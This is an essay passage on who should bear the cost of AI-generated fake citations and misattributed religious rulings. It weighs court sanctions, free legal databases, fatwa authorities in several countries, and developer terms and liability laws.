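The rising count is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the number of AI-assisted filings has probably grown quickly too and courts have become more alert. If AI-assisted filings tripled while the number with a caught fake doubled, the share with a caught fake would have fallen by a third. Nobody seems to know how many such filings there are. The count also can't include lawyers who started checking their citations because they had read about *Mata*. A better test would compare courts that began imposing heavy sanctions with similar courts that didn't, before and after the change.

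Typical fines may be too small to deter lawyers from skipping citation checks. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and needs ten minutes to check each of 15 citations would spend $750 worth of time on the brief. In Vaquill's data, 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a payment, and the median payment was $3,000. Using that median, skipping the check would cost about $800 on average if every unchecked brief contained a fake citation and courts caught them all, or about $200 if courts caught one in four.

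This leaves out the few very large awards, which raise the average. It also leaves out suspensions, lost clients and embarrassment, which may well deter lawyers more than the fines do. The judges in *Ayinde* acknowledged the impact of public criticism but thought it would rarely be enough alone, and that a referral to the lawyer's regulator would usually be appropriate.

No sanction can deter someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases, and people without lawyers often don't.

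### Checking without a subscription

Courts could reasonably hold self-represented litigants to the same rule as lawyers, because they chose to use a chatbot and their opponents shouldn't suffer for its mistakes. Liu and colleagues object that the rule is much harder to follow without a paid database.

CourtListener, a free database, lacked about 10% of the citations in one collection of real briefs. If a litigant checks 15 real citations there and each has a 10% chance of being missing, there is a 79% chance that at least one will be. The litigant can't tell whether that case is fake or just hard to find. They can pay for a search, drop a citation that may have helped them, or keep it and risk a sanction. A lawyer with Westlaw can usually settle the question in a minute or two.

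Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising sanctions without improving access, people without lawyers may stop using AI while law firms continue to benefit from it. Hiring a lawyer could even become cheaper and less risky than representing oneself. Self-represented litigants' share of the cases barely changed between Pfefferkorn's count and Vaquill's a year later, and UNC Law Library put it at about 60% in June, although Liu and colleagues write that it is rising steadily.

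Canada is the obvious comparison because anyone there can look up a case for free on CanLII, which a non-profit runs for the country's law societies. Even so, Macintosh Zheng found fictitious cases in 111 Canadian decisions up to March 2026, mostly submitted by people without lawyers. That would be equivalent to roughly 900 in the United States, which has about eight times Canada's population. Charlotin had 1,058 American cases in June. The dates and methods differ too much for a close comparison, but there is no sign that CanLII prevents most false citations.

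The better argument for free access is fairness, because a court can justly punish someone for not checking a case that anyone can look up for free. The main objection to making public bodies responsible is that access only makes checking possible. People still have to search for the case and read it to find out whether it supports their point.

Courts could make that second step easier by numbering the paragraphs of their decisions, as English and Canadian courts do. A reader can then find the cited passage in any copy, including a free one without page numbers. Courts can also move some of the work from the judge back to the person filing by demanding more precise citations. One federal judge in Ohio warned a lawyer that the court would "disregard citations to caselaw that are not supported by pinpoint citations".

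Liu and colleagues also want the guides that courts already give people without lawyers to include warnings about AI and instructions for checking citations. Florida's new order expressly leaves courts free to do this.

### Who may answer a religious question?

Muslim institutions have mostly tried to settle who may give a ruling, rather than who must check its citations. In a 2006 resolution, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, told Muslims not to take fatwas from unqualified people and warned that a fatwa published in the media often suits only the person who asked for it. The resolution is much older than chatbots, but the warning applies to a system that retrieves old fatwas for new users.

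At a national conference in 2023, scholars from Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, ruled that Muslims may not treat a chatbot's answers to religious questions as guidance, because nobody could guarantee that they were correct. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta accepts AI as an aid to muftis but not as a replacement for them, and held an international conference on the subject in August 2025. These positions are compatible, since a trained mufti who uses AI to search for texts can still check what it finds.

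Malaysia differs because its muftis hold public office. In the Federal Territories, which include Kuala Lumpur, a fatwa generally binds Muslim residents once the government publishes it in the official gazette. People can then check a supposed fatwa against an official text, although most everyday questions have no gazetted answer. Spreading an opinion contrary to a gazetted fatwa is an offence there, so someone who shared a chatbot's mistake could in principle be prosecuted.

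Classical jurists also discussed who pays when a fatwa is wrong. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i scholar, reports an opinion of Abu Ishaq al-Isfarayini about someone who destroys property because of a fatwa that contradicts a definitive text. In al-Isfarayini's view, a qualified mufti has to pay for the loss, but an unqualified one does not, because the questioner was at fault for asking him. By that reasoning, a person who relied on a chatbot would bear the loss. Al-Nawawi found the opinion problematic, and it seems especially harsh towards someone who had no scholar to ask.

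The case for making the reader check is weaker here than in law. Many classical books are free online, but a believer who doesn't read Arabic can't use most of them, and one who does may still mistake a view the author is rejecting for the author's own. Scholars are better able to check, but the work would take many of them.

Suppose that one in 100 of the roughly 31.5 million questions about Islam that ChatGPT receives each week asks for a ruling, and that a scholar needs ten minutes to check each answer. Checking them all would take 52,500 hours a week, the full-time work of about 1,300 scholars. For Ansari, which handles about 290 conversations a day, eight or nine scholars could check every conversation.

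Checking a sample is more realistic for a large service. If scholars examined 300 random answers and found no false attributions, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. At ten minutes per answer, this would take only 50 hours. But they would have to repeat the work whenever the model changed, and the overall rate could be low even if the rate for a less common school was high.

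Scholars reviewing a service's answers would have to find the book behind each attribution, check whether its author holds the view or only reports it, and decide whether the ruling fits the questioner's circumstances. Few scholars could do this for every school. Reviewers would sometimes disagree, so the service would need a way to settle disputes. It should also publish the names of the people who approved its answers, so that users can check the claim that scholars approved them.

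### The company that built the model

A developer can reduce errors for every user at once, which is far more efficient than asking millions of people to repeat the same checks. The developer also profits from the product and can measure how often it fails. The main objection to holding developers liable for every wrong answer is that they might stop their models from answering legal and religious questions at all. People with no lawyer or scholar to ask would lose the most.

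For now, developers use their contracts to put the duty to check output on users. Under OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, people must evaluate the accuracy of output before they use or share it, and should not treat it as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. The terms also limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred people from using its services to provide tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. That condition does little to help people who ask a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer.

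*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is one of the best-known rulings on wrong advice from a chatbot. The chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, which was false. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Because the ruling concerned the company that offered the chatbot, it is a better precedent against a law firm or fatwa website that offers one than against the company that built the underlying model.

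A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including that the user was partly to blame.

A new European Union directive on defective products covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so it would usually not cover a lost lawsuit or a wrongly divided inheritance. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on liability for AI, which leaves most such claims to national law.

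The signer's duty also makes it harder to shift the loss to a developer. A plaintiff claiming negligence over wrong advice would generally have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the answer. A lawyer would struggle to show that after a court had sanctioned him for failing to check it. A self-represented litigant might have a better chance, but the on-screen warnings would still count against them.

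A more modest duty for developers would be to publish how often their tools make these errors. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should decide how much risk of a wrong citation is acceptable. He adds that they can choose well only if evaluations report both how often a tool gives a wrong citation when no suitable authority is available and how often it refuses when one is. Publishing both rates would inform that choice and leave the signer responsible. It would help law firms more than it would help users of free chatbots, who usually can't adjust how cautious the tool is.
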